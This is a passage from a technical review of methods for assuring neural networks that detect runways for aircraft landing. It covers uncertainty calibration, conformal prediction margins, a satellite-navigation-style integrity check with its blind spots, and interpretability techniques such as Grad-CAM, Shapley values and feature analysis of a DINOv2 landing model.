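where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted coordinate. For an error of two pixels, the loss is 2.0 if $\sigma$ is 1, about 1.2 if $\sigma$ is 2 and about 1.5 if $\sigma$ is 4. Too small a value makes the first term large, and too large a value raises the second. Over many images, training pushes $\sigma$ towards the typical size of the error on images of that kind. This learned variance needs no labels beyond the true positions. Valentin and colleagues obtain it from one extra layer with eight outputs, two for each corner.

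Klushyn and colleagues add uncertainty outputs to a finished network without changing its original weights. The predicted corners stay the same, so the developers may not have to repeat the evaluation of the original predictions. The stated uncertainty then also includes the network's own systematic errors, but only those that occur on images like the training data.

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles estimate lack of knowledge from disagreement. Suppose two networks each give "runway" a probability of 0.5. Their average is 0.5, and they agree that the image is ambiguous. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but now each network is sure and at least one has learned something wrong. For a corner position, the two sources add up:

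$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the stated variances} + \text{variance of the predicted positions}$$

If five networks place a corner at columns 400, 401, 402, 403 and 404, each with a standard deviation of one pixel, the noise contributes 1 to the variance and the disagreement contributes 2. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7 pixels.

| Method | What it computes | Extra work for each image | Main source of uncertainty |
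|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | The largest class probability | None | Noise in the data |
| Temperature scaling | The same probability, with all scores divided by $T$ | One division per class | No new source, only a correction of the average level |
| Learned variance | An expected error size for each output | A few more outputs | Noise in the data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The spread over repeated runs with random nodes switched off | Up to ten times the computation for ten runs | Lack of knowledge |
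| Deep ensemble | The spread over separately trained networks | Five times the computation and memory for five networks | Lack of knowledge |

The extra computation matters on an aircraft. The networks of Valentin and colleagues process 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop, so ten dropout runs in sequence would reduce this to between three and six. In the Florida landing trials, the prototype computer ran its runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds during sharp turns. Five such detectors in sequence would take seven seconds, in which a light aircraft flying at 36 metres per second travels about 250 metres. A processor with spare capacity could run them in parallel, but this would use more power and memory.

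Dropout also makes the output random, so the same image can produce different predictions unless the developers fix in advance which nodes to switch off. An ensemble avoids this, but its networks can share errors caused by gaps in the training data. If none of the training images shows snow, for example, all five networks may predict the same wrong edge.

### Calibration results for aircraft and spacecraft

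Valentin and colleagues tested a runway-corner network with learned variances on 1,261 validation images from the first LARD collection. The average error was 0.8 pixels, and the typical predicted standard deviation was about one pixel. They found that the predicted ranges were close to calibrated but slightly too narrow, and suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the errors follow a normal distribution and their standard deviation is 20% larger than predicted, a nominal 95% range contains the true coordinate only about 90% of the time.

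This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. They split the images at random, so the same runway could appear in both training and validation. They also cropped each image to show the whole runway, which assumes that the detector in the previous stage never fails. The suggested 20% comes from the validation images, so it would have to be confirmed on new images. They call for further studies on real images and warn that the network can be confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data, so they add a geometric check that does not assume the stated uncertainty is correct.

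A pose computed from calibrated corners can still be miscalibrated, because the calculation can distort the uncertainty. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (2024) compares three ways of computing the pose for a runway approach, and judges the results by both calibration and sharpness. For spacecraft, *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes the conventional method, which computes a single pose from the most likely position of each keypoint and gives no indication of how reliable that pose is. The paper uses conformal prediction to add error bounds from outside the model.

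Some engineers would rather estimate the risk to the aircraft directly. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) studies a simulated drone taxiing along the centreline. A separate statistical model uses the camera images, the network's position estimates and the aircraft's recent movement to compute the probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the centreline. This probability is closer to what an operator needs than a corner's standard deviation, but engineers would have to check its calibration too.

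### Sandia's maturity levels

Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026), at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, propose using such figures to decide how far a system has progressed towards certification. Their paper, *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, concerns AI that senses and acts in the physical world. At each stage of development, their framework would assign a maturity level to each characteristic of trustworthy AI listed by the US standards institute NIST.

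Their example for robustness has five levels. At the first, developers have tried a few scenarios informally. At the second, they have documented tests for the known operating conditions. At the third, they use measurements to choose tests and put numerical limits on performance. The fourth requires statistical guarantees, such as those from conformal prediction, and the fifth requires mathematical proofs about components that together cover the whole system.

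Measures of uncertainty, including calibration error, are their main example of evidence for such levels. A threshold on uncertainty can set a pass mark in testing and trigger an action in service, such as asking a person to review an image. Developers can use the same measures earlier to find missing data.

Darling and colleagues are trying this on a network that detects drones in images. They mainly use ensembles to find images with high uncertainty, generate similar synthetic images, retrain the networks and measure the uncertainty again. In preliminary results, the model was less likely to be right when its uncertainty was high. They report no calibration figures, and the correlation alone does not establish calibration. A model whose confidence is 0.99 on easy images and 0.95 on hard ones would show the same correlation even if it were right on only half the hard ones.

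A requirement that limits a model's uncertainty would also have to limit its calibration error. One of the paper's examples is a system that must keep its uncertainty below 0.3 in specified weather, which an overconfident model would easily pass. The paper doesn't say where to set the thresholds, or how to convert a finding such as high uncertainty over forests at dusk into a maturity score.

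## The case for error bounds set from outside the model

Calibration corrects a network's confidence score, but the score still comes from the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists overconfidence in wrong predictions among the known weaknesses of deep networks. Some researchers therefore treat the score as a rough indication at most, and set bounds on the error using information from outside the network. They can measure the typical size of its errors on labelled images kept out of training. They can also check whether the four runway corners it predicts match the runway's known shape.

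### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns errors measured on held-out images into a margin around new predictions. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe its most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For the column of a runway corner, the steps are:

1. Choose a score that grows as predictions get worse, such as the distance in pixels between the predicted and true columns.
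2. Compute the score on $n$ labelled calibration images that played no part in training.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the margin $\hat{q}$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Here $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Extend each new prediction by $\hat{q}$ in both directions.

With 99 calibration images and 90% coverage, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 2.4 pixels and, in a new image, the network predicts a corner at column 412, the range runs from 409.6 to 414.4.

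The coverage theorem limits how often such ranges fail:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the range contains the true value}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 99 images, the probability is between 90% and 91%, where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The proof involves ranking the new image's score together with the 99 calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it does not exceed the margin.

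The theorem requires exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the 100 images is equally likely. Independent images from the same conditions satisfy this. Ninety-nine frames from one landing and one frame from the next do not, because the 99 resemble each other more than they resemble the last frame. The theorem holds for any network, but a poor one gets wide margins. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes error bounds that assume nothing about the model and very little about the data.

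For a classifier, the result is a set of classes instead of a range. The score can be one minus the probability the network gave the true class. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.67 for "runway", 0.24 for "taxiway" and 0.09 for "road", so the set contains "runway" and "taxiway".

A fixed margin of 2.4 pixels is too wide on clear images and too narrow on hazy ones. To adapt it, developers can divide each error by the standard deviation $\sigma$ that the network predicts for it. If the predicted values are right and the errors follow a normal distribution, $\hat{q}$ for 90% coverage is close to 1.64. If it is 1.97, the errors are about 20% larger than predicted, and the margin corrects for this. An image with a predicted $\sigma$ of 1 pixel then gets a margin of about 2 pixels, and one with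 a $\sigma$ of 3 gets about 6. The coverage would still hold even if the network's $\sigma$ values were random, but the margins would no longer be wider on the difficult images.

### How many calibration images

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, and any one set gives a coverage above or below it. For 99 images, Angelopoulos and Bates's formula gives a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A team with an unlucky set could have a true coverage of 86% without having made a mistake. With 1,000 images, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, the coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

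Low error rates need far more data. For 99.9% coverage from 99 images, $k$ is 100, but there is no 100th calibration score, so the margin is infinite. An error rate of one in 100,000 takes at least 99,999 calibration images. With exactly that many, the margin is the largest error among them, so a single wrong label could set it.

### Conformal margins for runway boxes

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies the method to two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. The researchers trained both on 11,546 synthetic images from the first LARD collection. For the conformal experiments, they used images from the collection's test set, which also includes real photographs. They require the enlarged box to contain the whole true box because the next stage needs the whole runway in its crop.

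Each side of the box has its own score, the distance by which the true box extends beyond the predicted one on that side. An additive margin enlarges every box by the same number of pixels. For a multiplicative margin, the researchers divide the scores by the box's width or height, so every box grows by the same percentage. Because a box fails if any side falls short, they divide the permitted error rate by four, a step called the Bonferroni correction. Their target was 70% coverage, so each side may fall short in 7.5% of cases, and the total failure rate stays within 30% even if no two sides ever fail on the same image.

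| Detector | Margin | Coverage | Average margin per side (pixels) | Stretch | mAP | Conformal mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | None | – | – | – | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5 | Additive | 77.1% | 8.8 | 1.16 | 92.7% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5 | Multiplicative | 75.9% | 12.2 | 1.13 | 96.2% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6 | None | – | – | – | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv6 | Additive | 75.7% | 7.0 | 1.13 | 95.1% | 55.8% |
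| YOLOv6 | Multiplicative | 73.9% | 9.9 | 1.11 | 96.7% | 52.7% |

Coverage exceeded the target in all four cases. The researchers attribute this to the Bonferroni correction, which is too conservative when one bad prediction misses on several sides. Stretch is the square root of the enlarged area divided by the original area, so a stretch of 1.16 means an area about 35% larger. The enlarged boxes average roughly 190 to 200 pixels on a side across near and distant runways.

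Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard detection score described earlier, here with a minimum overlap ratio of 0.5. Conformal mAP also requires the predicted box to contain the whole true box. The original detectors fail almost completely on this measure, although their mAP is above 96%. If each side of a box is equally likely to fall just inside or just outside the true edge, only one box in 16 contains the entire runway. Most of the strips of runway that the boxes miss are thin. When the researchers averaged the score over containment requirements from 80% to 100%, the original detectors scored 47% and 52%, and the enlarged boxes scored 81% to 82%.

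The additive margin lowers ordinary mAP more than the multiplicative one, probably because distant runways have small boxes. Adding 9 pixels to each side of a box 200 pixels square leaves an overlap ratio of 0.84 with the original, but the same margin on a box 20 pixels square leaves 0.28, which is too low to count as a detection.

The experiment shows that the method works on runway images, but its 70% target is far below what a landing system needs. Up to three boxes in ten may still cut off part of the runway. A stricter target would require larger boxes, but the paper does not report how much larger. The margins cannot help when the detector misses the runway, because there is no box to enlarge. The researchers warn that the guarantee depends on calibration images that match the conditions of use.

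### Average coverage and night approaches

Suppose 10% of an airline's approaches take place at night, and the calibration images have the same mix. If every daytime error is below 3 pixels and every night error is above 3, a 90% target produces a margin of about 3 pixels. The ranges contain the true corner on every daytime approach and on no night approach. The average coverage is 90%, as the theorem guarantees.

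A pilot landing at night needs conditional coverage, meaning a 90% chance that the predicted range contains the true value for the particular image in front of the camera. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. A calibration set almost never contains that same image, so it holds no direct evidence about the error there. Similar images help only if errors change smoothly between images. Without that assumption, the error could jump at the new image, and only an unlimited range is safe. Earlier proofs showed that when inputs vary continuously, any method with guaranteed conditional coverage must give ranges of infinite expected length for almost every input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility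 results for estimates of the mean or median at a single input.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of cases. A team can meet it by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, and even if they all fall in one subgroup of 10%, that subgroup's failure rate is 5%. The higher target makes the ranges wider. For normally distributed errors, the margin grows by 43%, from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can do essentially better than this crude solution.

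Their solution is grouped calibration, in which a team names the subgroups in advance and computes a separate margin for each. In the example above, 99 night images might give a margin of 8 pixels, while the daytime margin stays just under 3. Both groups then have at least 90% coverage. To check the result, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest reporting the lowest coverage in any group alongside the average.

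Grouped calibration needs labelled images for every group. Two light conditions, three distances and three kinds of weather make 18 groups, or 18,000 images at 1,000 per group. The aircraft must also determine in flight which group applies. It can use a clock to identify night, but the distance to the runway may be what the camera is supposed to measure. The guarantee applies only to the chosen groups, so a margin that covers 90% of night approaches may fail on most night approaches to a wet runway.

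### A check from satellite navigation

Conformal margins are calculated from past errors, so they cannot show that the current prediction is unusually bad. Safety engineers traditionally look for such faults by comparing a component's output with a second source of the same information. Dario and colleagues point out that computer vision often has no straightforward alternative to a deep network to serve as that second source. Valentin and colleagues instead check the prediction against the runway's surveyed shape, using a test adapted from satellite navigation.

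A satellite receiver measures its distance to each satellite. It has four unknowns, three for its position and one for its clock error, so four satellites are enough to compute a position. A fifth lets it check the measurements, because if no position and clock error fit all five distances, at least one distance is wrong. This check is called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM).

Valentin and colleagues trained networks to predict the four runway corners on 10,093 LARD images, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. They compared their heatmap method with a conventional output layer that computes the coordinates directly. The heatmaps reduced the average pixel error from 1.46 to 0.80 with ResNet18, from 2.50 to 0.65 with ResNet50, and from 10.59 to 0.50 with EfficientNet B5. The researchers used ResNet18 for the remaining tests. The check needs the standard deviations that the network outputs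 to distinguish large errors from ordinary ones.

From the pose fitted to the four predicted corners, the check computes where the surveyed corners would appear. It then adds up the squared differences from the predictions, each relative to its stated uncertainty:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left[ \frac{(\hat{u}_k - \tilde{u}_k)^2}{\sigma_{u,k}^2} + \frac{(\hat{v}_k - \tilde{v}_k)^2}{\sigma_{v,k}^2} \right]$$

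Here $(\hat{u}_k, \hat{v}_k)$ is the predicted position of corner $k$, $(\tilde{u}_k, \tilde{v}_k)$ is its position according to the fitted pose, and the $\sigma$ values are the stated standard deviations. If every standard deviation is one pixel, $T$ is 2 when all eight coordinates differ by half a pixel and 8 when they all differ by one pixel.

Eight coordinates minus six fitted pose values leave two degrees of freedom. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and as large as the network states, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

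$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/2}$$

Setting this probability to 5% gives a threshold of 5.99. A $T$ of 2 passes and a $T$ of 8 fails.

Valentin and colleagues let the designer choose the false-alarm rate and derive the threshold from it. A rate of 5% would be unusable in flight, because at 30 images per second it means more than one false alarm every second. Bruvik and colleagues allow one false alarm in 100,000 images, which raises the threshold to about 23. This is roughly one false alarm an hour if the errors in successive frames are independent, but the differences have to be about twice as large as with a 5% rate before the check rejects an image.

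Engineers who want to reuse the method should follow the paper's text rather than its printed algorithm. The algorithm rejects the image if the probability density at $T$ is above the threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is highest at zero, so this rule would reject the best fits first.

### What the check caught

On the 1,261 validation images, the values of $T$ closely matched the theoretical distribution. Valentin and colleagues had seen the network place the far end of a runway 184 m from its true position, so they imitated this mistake by displacing the far end by the same distance in every image. No plausible pose fits both the correct near corners and the displaced far ones, and the new values of $T$ were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that $T$ can reveal one large, artificial error, but they do not give detection rates for smaller errors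 or other kinds.

The check also partly depends on the network, because it uses the network's stated uncertainties. If the true errors are 20% larger than stated, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 5.99 rises from 5% to about 12%. Heavy-tailed errors, which Klushyn and colleagues found for keypoints on people, would also cause more false alarms. If the stated uncertainties are too large, $T$ shrinks and the check misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues prefer slight underconfidence for safety, but they acknowledge that it makes this check less sensitive.

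### Errors that fit the runway

An error passes the check if the wrong corners match what the camera would see from a different pose. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, side by side and 300 m apart, and the network finds the corners of the wrong one. All four corners fit the surveyed shape, so the program computes a pose 300 m to one side of the true one, and $T$ contains only ordinary noise. A satellite position accurate to 10 m would reveal the mistake, but the camera is meant to work when satellite signals are jammed or false.

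A runway of a different size can pass too. If the network finds a runway with the same proportions as the surveyed one but nine tenths its size, its corners form the same pattern that the surveyed runway would form from farther away. The fit is again perfect, and the computed distance and height are both 11% too large.

Errors that all four corners share are also hard to detect. If every predicted corner lies 10 pixels too far right, the program calculates that the camera has turned slightly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corners' errors become more correlated, and that it can miss perfectly correlated errors. Knowing the aircraft's orientation from another instrument helps, because the program can then no longer treat the shift as a turn. No single sideways movement fits the shift either, because with the camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulated, 10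 pixels correspond to 1.4 m at the near end of the runway, 1 km away, and 5.4 m at the far end, 4 km away.

Even independent errors can escape the check if they affect two corners. Each corner can move in two independent directions, making four in total, but the check has two degrees of freedom and can register only two of them, so some combinations of errors go undetected. Bruvik and colleagues therefore consider only single-corner faults when the system has four corners, and need at least five points to monitor faults in pairs. Klushyn and colleagues propose discarding points with high stated uncertainty before computing the pose. With four corners, discarding even one leaves six numbers for six unknowns, so the check can no longer detect any errors.

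Because some errors always pass the check, Bruvik and colleagues compute how far those errors could shift the pose. For each corner, they look for the error that shifts the pose most while changing $T$ least. They take the largest such error that the check still has a small but real chance of missing, and add an allowance for ordinary noise. The result, called a protection level, is the worst-case bound mentioned at the start. If it exceeds the largest error that is safe for the operation, the aircraft has to rely on other instruments.

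Using more points reduces the bound. At 1 km from the runway, the bound along the runway falls from over 400 m with four corners to roughly 32 m with 20 points and below 26 m with 30. The extra points lie along the runway's edges, so the network has to find those reliably too. The bound is proportional to the network's uncertainty estimate, so if that estimate is half the true error, the bound is half as large as it should be.

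The bound also depends on how often the network gets a corner badly wrong. Engineers have historical records of satellite faults, but no comparable record exists for networks that predict keypoints. Bruvik and colleagues therefore assume that each corner fails once in 10,000 images, independently of the others. Under this assumption, all four corners fail together once in $10^{16}$ images. But a network that picks the wrong parallel runway gets all four wrong with a single mistake, so the failures are not always independent.

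## The case for explaining the model's responses

Stability tests, calibration figures and error bounds describe a model's outputs but do not show how the network arrived at them. Supporters of interpretability argue that more testing cannot show this either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) cites the aviation software standard DO-178C, under which testing is only one part of verification because it cannot show the absence of errors.

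With conventional software, engineers can also read the program. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), by a research group whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, explains that current processes require explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace to the source code. A neural network's source code describes only its layers and arithmetic, while the network's behaviour depends mainly on the learned weights.

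An explanation might show whether a model locates runway corners by a bar of lights, like the imaginary model described earlier, or by the runway's painted edges, even if both kinds of model have the same test scores. But explanations do not replace tests. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA calls explainability impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance.

### What developers, investigators and pilots need

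EASA distinguishes the explanations people need during development or after a flight from those they need while operating the system. A developer may want details of the network's inner workings that would be useless to a pilot.

Developers and certification authorities use explanations to connect inputs with outputs, find bias from the training data and check for unintended behaviour. They may need to explain the whole model or a single output. An explanation of the whole runway model could be a catalogue of the visual patterns that activate different parts of the network, while an explanation of one output could be a map of the pixels that most affected a corner's predicted position. EASA refers developers to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) for methods of both kinds.

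Accident investigators have to explain one past event. EASA wants recordings from which they can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, stored in crashworthy memory if the system is airborne. With the recorded images and the model's weights, investigators can rerun a deterministic model and apply explanation methods that are far too slow to use in flight. They cannot do this if the recorder kept only the predicted corners. Recording every image takes a lot of storage, because uncompressed colour images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, at 30 per second, take up about 5.7 gigabytes a minute. Compression saves space but alters pixels, and an unstable model might then give a different prediction from the one it gave in flight.

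Flight crews need explanations that are clear, relevant, valid and short enough for the situation. In an emergency, an explanation may not help the pilot until afterwards. But if a system is about to lower the undercarriage, which affects how the aircraft flies, the crew needs to know beforehand. Training provides some of the explanation in advance. A pilot who has learned that a camera system loses accuracy in haze can interpret its warnings without further detail.

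How much explanation crews need also depends on what the system does. EASA expects no special explanations for systems that only add to what the crew can perceive, such as a display that highlights nearby aircraft. A display of the camera's position estimate might also qualify. Systems that help with decisions need more explanation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes one from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and is meant to make its reasoning traceable.

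EASA's guidance also counts an indication of the model's confidence as part of explainability. During a landing, a warning that the position estimate is unreliable is probably more useful to a pilot than a map of the pixels that influenced it. EASA does not expect every explanation to increase trust, because one that reveals a malfunction should not.

### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

An attribution method needs one number to explain. For the runway-corner model, this could be the predicted column $\hat{u}$ of the near left corner. A gradient map gives the derivative of that number with respect to every pixel value $x_p$:

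$$G_p = \frac{\partial \hat{u}}{\partial x_p}$$

If $G_p$ is 0.5, raising that pixel's value by 0.1 moves the predicted corner about 0.05 pixels to the right. The computation takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses. For a model that relies on the painted edges, the map would probably show fine speckles along the edges near the corner and weaker ones elsewhere. For the model that relies on the lights, the strongest speckles would be on the lights.

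Gradients only describe the effects of tiny changes. Suppose a score equals a feature's value $a$ but cannot exceed 1. At $a = 2$ the gradient is zero, because a small change in $a$ doesn't affect the score, but removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the feature maps of a late layer instead of the pixels. It computes the gradient of the chosen score with respect to each map $A^k$ and averages it over all positions to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

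$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

If two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with values of 4 and 1 in those maps gets 1.8, and a cell with values of 0 and 5 gets −1, which is set to zero. The result is a smooth patch of colour over part of the image, perhaps the near end of the runway. If the maps have 7 by 7 cells and the image has 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. That may be enough to distinguish the lights from the runway, but not a corner from the stripes beside it.

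If a corner model uses a single linear step to turn its feature maps into the heatmap, Grad-CAM applied to the corner's column coordinate gives every map a weight of exactly zero. This is because raising a feature equally at all positions adds the same amount to every heatmap score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Engineers therefore have to apply Grad-CAM to the heatmap score of the cell nearest the predicted corner.

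### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time, for example with a grey square, and measures how the prediction changes. For the corner model, the result is a grid of distances in pixels. If covering the lights moves the predicted near left corner by 12 pixels and covering the corner itself moves it by only one, an engineer can see that something is wrong. A grid of 16 by 16 squares requires 256 extra runs, or about nine seconds at 30 images per second. That is fast enough for a developer or investigator but too slow for an explanation during landing.

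Occlusion can miss features that substitute for each other. Suppose the model can find a corner from either the stripes or the lights, and the score is the share of the heatmap at the correct place:

| Visible parts | Share at the correct place |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Stripes only | 0.8 |
| Lights only | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Covering the stripes or the lights alone lowers the share by only 0.1. Occlusion therefore suggests that neither matters much, but the model needs at least one of them to work.

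Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by adding the parts in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. The stripes contribute 0.8 when they come first and 0.1 when they come after the lights, an average of 0.45. The lights also get 0.45, and together the two values add up to the full 0.9. For $n$ parts and a score $v$, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{all orders}} \left[ v(\text{parts up to and including } i) - v(\text{parts before } i) \right]$$

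For a runway image, the output could be a picture divided into regions, each labelled with its contribution to the heatmap score. Twenty regions have more than a million combinations, so practical methods estimate the contributions from a sample of them.

### Concepts and internal features

A map can highlight a region without showing which of its properties mattered. If it highlights the runway threshold, the model may be using the stripes, their contrast or the colour of the tarmac.

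Concept-based methods test for a property that people choose in advance. To test for approach lights, engineers collect images with and without lights and record the numbers that each image produces inside the network. They fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups, which gives a direction $v$ pointing from "no lights" to "lights". For a new image, they compute how much a small step in that direction changes the score $h$ of the predicted heatmap cell:

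$$S = \nabla_z h \cdot v$$

Here $z$ is the set of internal numbers. The output is a statistic instead of a picture, such as that the concept of lights raised the score for the near left corner in 83% of images. A reviewer can use this statistic to check directly for a shortcut, but only one that someone already suspects.

Analysis of internal features works in the opposite order. A program first finds recurring patterns in the network's internal numbers, and people then have to interpret each pattern by looking at the image patches that activate it most strongly. For one runway image, the output might be a list of active features, such as a tarmac edge or a horizon, with sample patches for each.

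### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion tests measure how faithfully an explanation reflects the network's computation by removing parts of an image in order of attributed importance, most important first. If the explanation is faithful, the network's score should fall quickly. Insertion tests start with a blank or blurred image and restore the most important parts first, so the score should rise quickly.

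The table shows a made-up comparison of two explanations for the same prediction. The score is again the share of the heatmap at the original corner position.

| Share of the image removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, explanation A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.21 |
| Deletion, explanation B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.51 |
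| Insertion, explanation A | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, explanation B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.39 |

A lower area is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion, so A is more faithful on both tests. A weakness of these tests is that an image with large parts missing is unlike anything in the training data.

*More Than Words* (2021) uses a related score for text classifiers, the share of the input that must be removed before the prediction changes. For runway corners, engineers could measure how much of the image they must cover before a predicted corner moves by more than two pixels.

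### The information transfer rate

Tests of faithfulness involve only the model and the explanation. To measure whether people understand the explanation, The Aerospace Corporation's framework proposes the information transfer rate. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, define it as

$$\mathrm{ITR} = \frac{I(\hat{Y}_H, \hat{Y}_{ML})}{t}$$

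where $\hat{Y}_H$ are the person's answers, $\hat{Y}_{ML}$ the model's predictions and $t$ the average time per answer in seconds. The mutual information $I$, in bits, measures how much the person's answers reveal about the model's predictions. The person sees the input and the explanation but not the prediction itself.

For example, a user might look at images with two parallel runways and say which one the model chose. If the model chooses each runway equally often, perfect agreement scores one bit and random guessing scores zero. Always answering "left" also scores zero, even if the model chooses the left runway in nine images out of ten. Under percentage agreement, that user would score 90%.

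Suppose an explanation raises the agreement but takes time to read:

| | Agreement | Time per image | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 0.6 bits | 2 seconds | 0.30 bits per second |
| With the explanation | 0.8 bits | 4 seconds | 0.20 bits per second |

If the user's mistakes are evenly spread between the two runways, these figures correspond to about 92% and 97% agreement. The explanation removes more than half of the mistakes, but the rate falls by a third. To keep the rate at 0.30, the user would have to answer in under 2.7 seconds. A pilot might be better off without the explanation, but an investigator with weeks to spare would still want it, so choosing between explanations by rate alone favours users who have little time.

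The rate also rises when users accept the model's mistakes, so Schmidt and Biessmann compute it a second time, using the true answers instead of the model's predictions, and divide the first rate by the second. A ratio above one means that users follow the model more closely than they follow the truth. In their trial with film reviews, the explanation with the highest rate had a ratio of 1.2, a sign of too much trust. *More Than Words* uses only the version with true answers, which measures whether an explanation helps people do the task but not whether it helps them understand the model.

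### Looking inside a landing network

Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues analysed internal features using runway images. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its internal computations. They propose that, as a minimum condition for approval, a landing model must separate content, such as runway edges and markings, from style, such as haze and colour, and base its predictions mostly on content.

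The network is DINOv2-S, a vision transformer that divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 square patches. Its layers repeatedly exchange information between patches and produce an embedding of 384 numbers for each patch. For each of the four runway corners, a final step turns every embedding into a score and locates the corner from these scores with the heatmap method described earlier. This step has only about 1,500 weights, so the network must do nearly all the processing needed to find the runway while computing the embeddings.

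The images come from Bougacha and colleagues' LARD 2.0 collection, in four visual styles: the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. About 64% come from airports with parallel runways, so the researchers painted a small coloured square in the top left of those images to show which runway was intended. A program tried random crops of each image until one contained the whole runway, because the researchers assumed that an earlier stage would find the runway in flight.

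They trained one version from a network pretrained on general images and another from random weights. Each result is an average over five training runs.

| | With earlier training | From random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Median error on training images | 1.3 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
| Median error on test images | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| Mean error on test images | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Reliance on content features | 82% | 80% |

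Valentin and colleagues consider a median error of 1.9 pixels typically acceptable for computing a pose. They also warn that errors above two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Half of the test images had an average error above 1.9 pixels.

**Internal features.** They assumed that each embedding $z$ is a sum of a few meaningful directions:

$$z = x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_{512} d_{512}$$

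Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and at most eight of the 512 amounts $x_j$ can be nonzero. An embedding at the side of a runway might combine a large amount of "tarmac edge" with a small amount of "satellite colours". The K-SVD algorithm finds the directions by alternately choosing the best amounts for the current directions and improving the directions. The researchers ran it on about 237,000 embeddings from 47,472 test images, mostly from the patches with the most influence on the corners. The features reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the embeddings.

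To sort the features, they measured how often each one was active in each visual style. A feature active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches across the four styles responds to something they have in common. One active in 20% of X-Plane patches and no others probably responds to the simulator's graphics. They divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean, which gives 0.07 for the first feature and 1.7 for the second. They labelled the half of the features with the lower ratios as content and the other half as style. In a slightly curated selection, the content features were most active on threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, while the style features were most active on textures and rendering artefacts.

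They then estimated how much the final step relies on each feature by multiplying the feature's effect on the corner scores by its average activity. Content features accounted for 82% of the total. The paper's abstract describes this as "almost all", but 18% came from style features.

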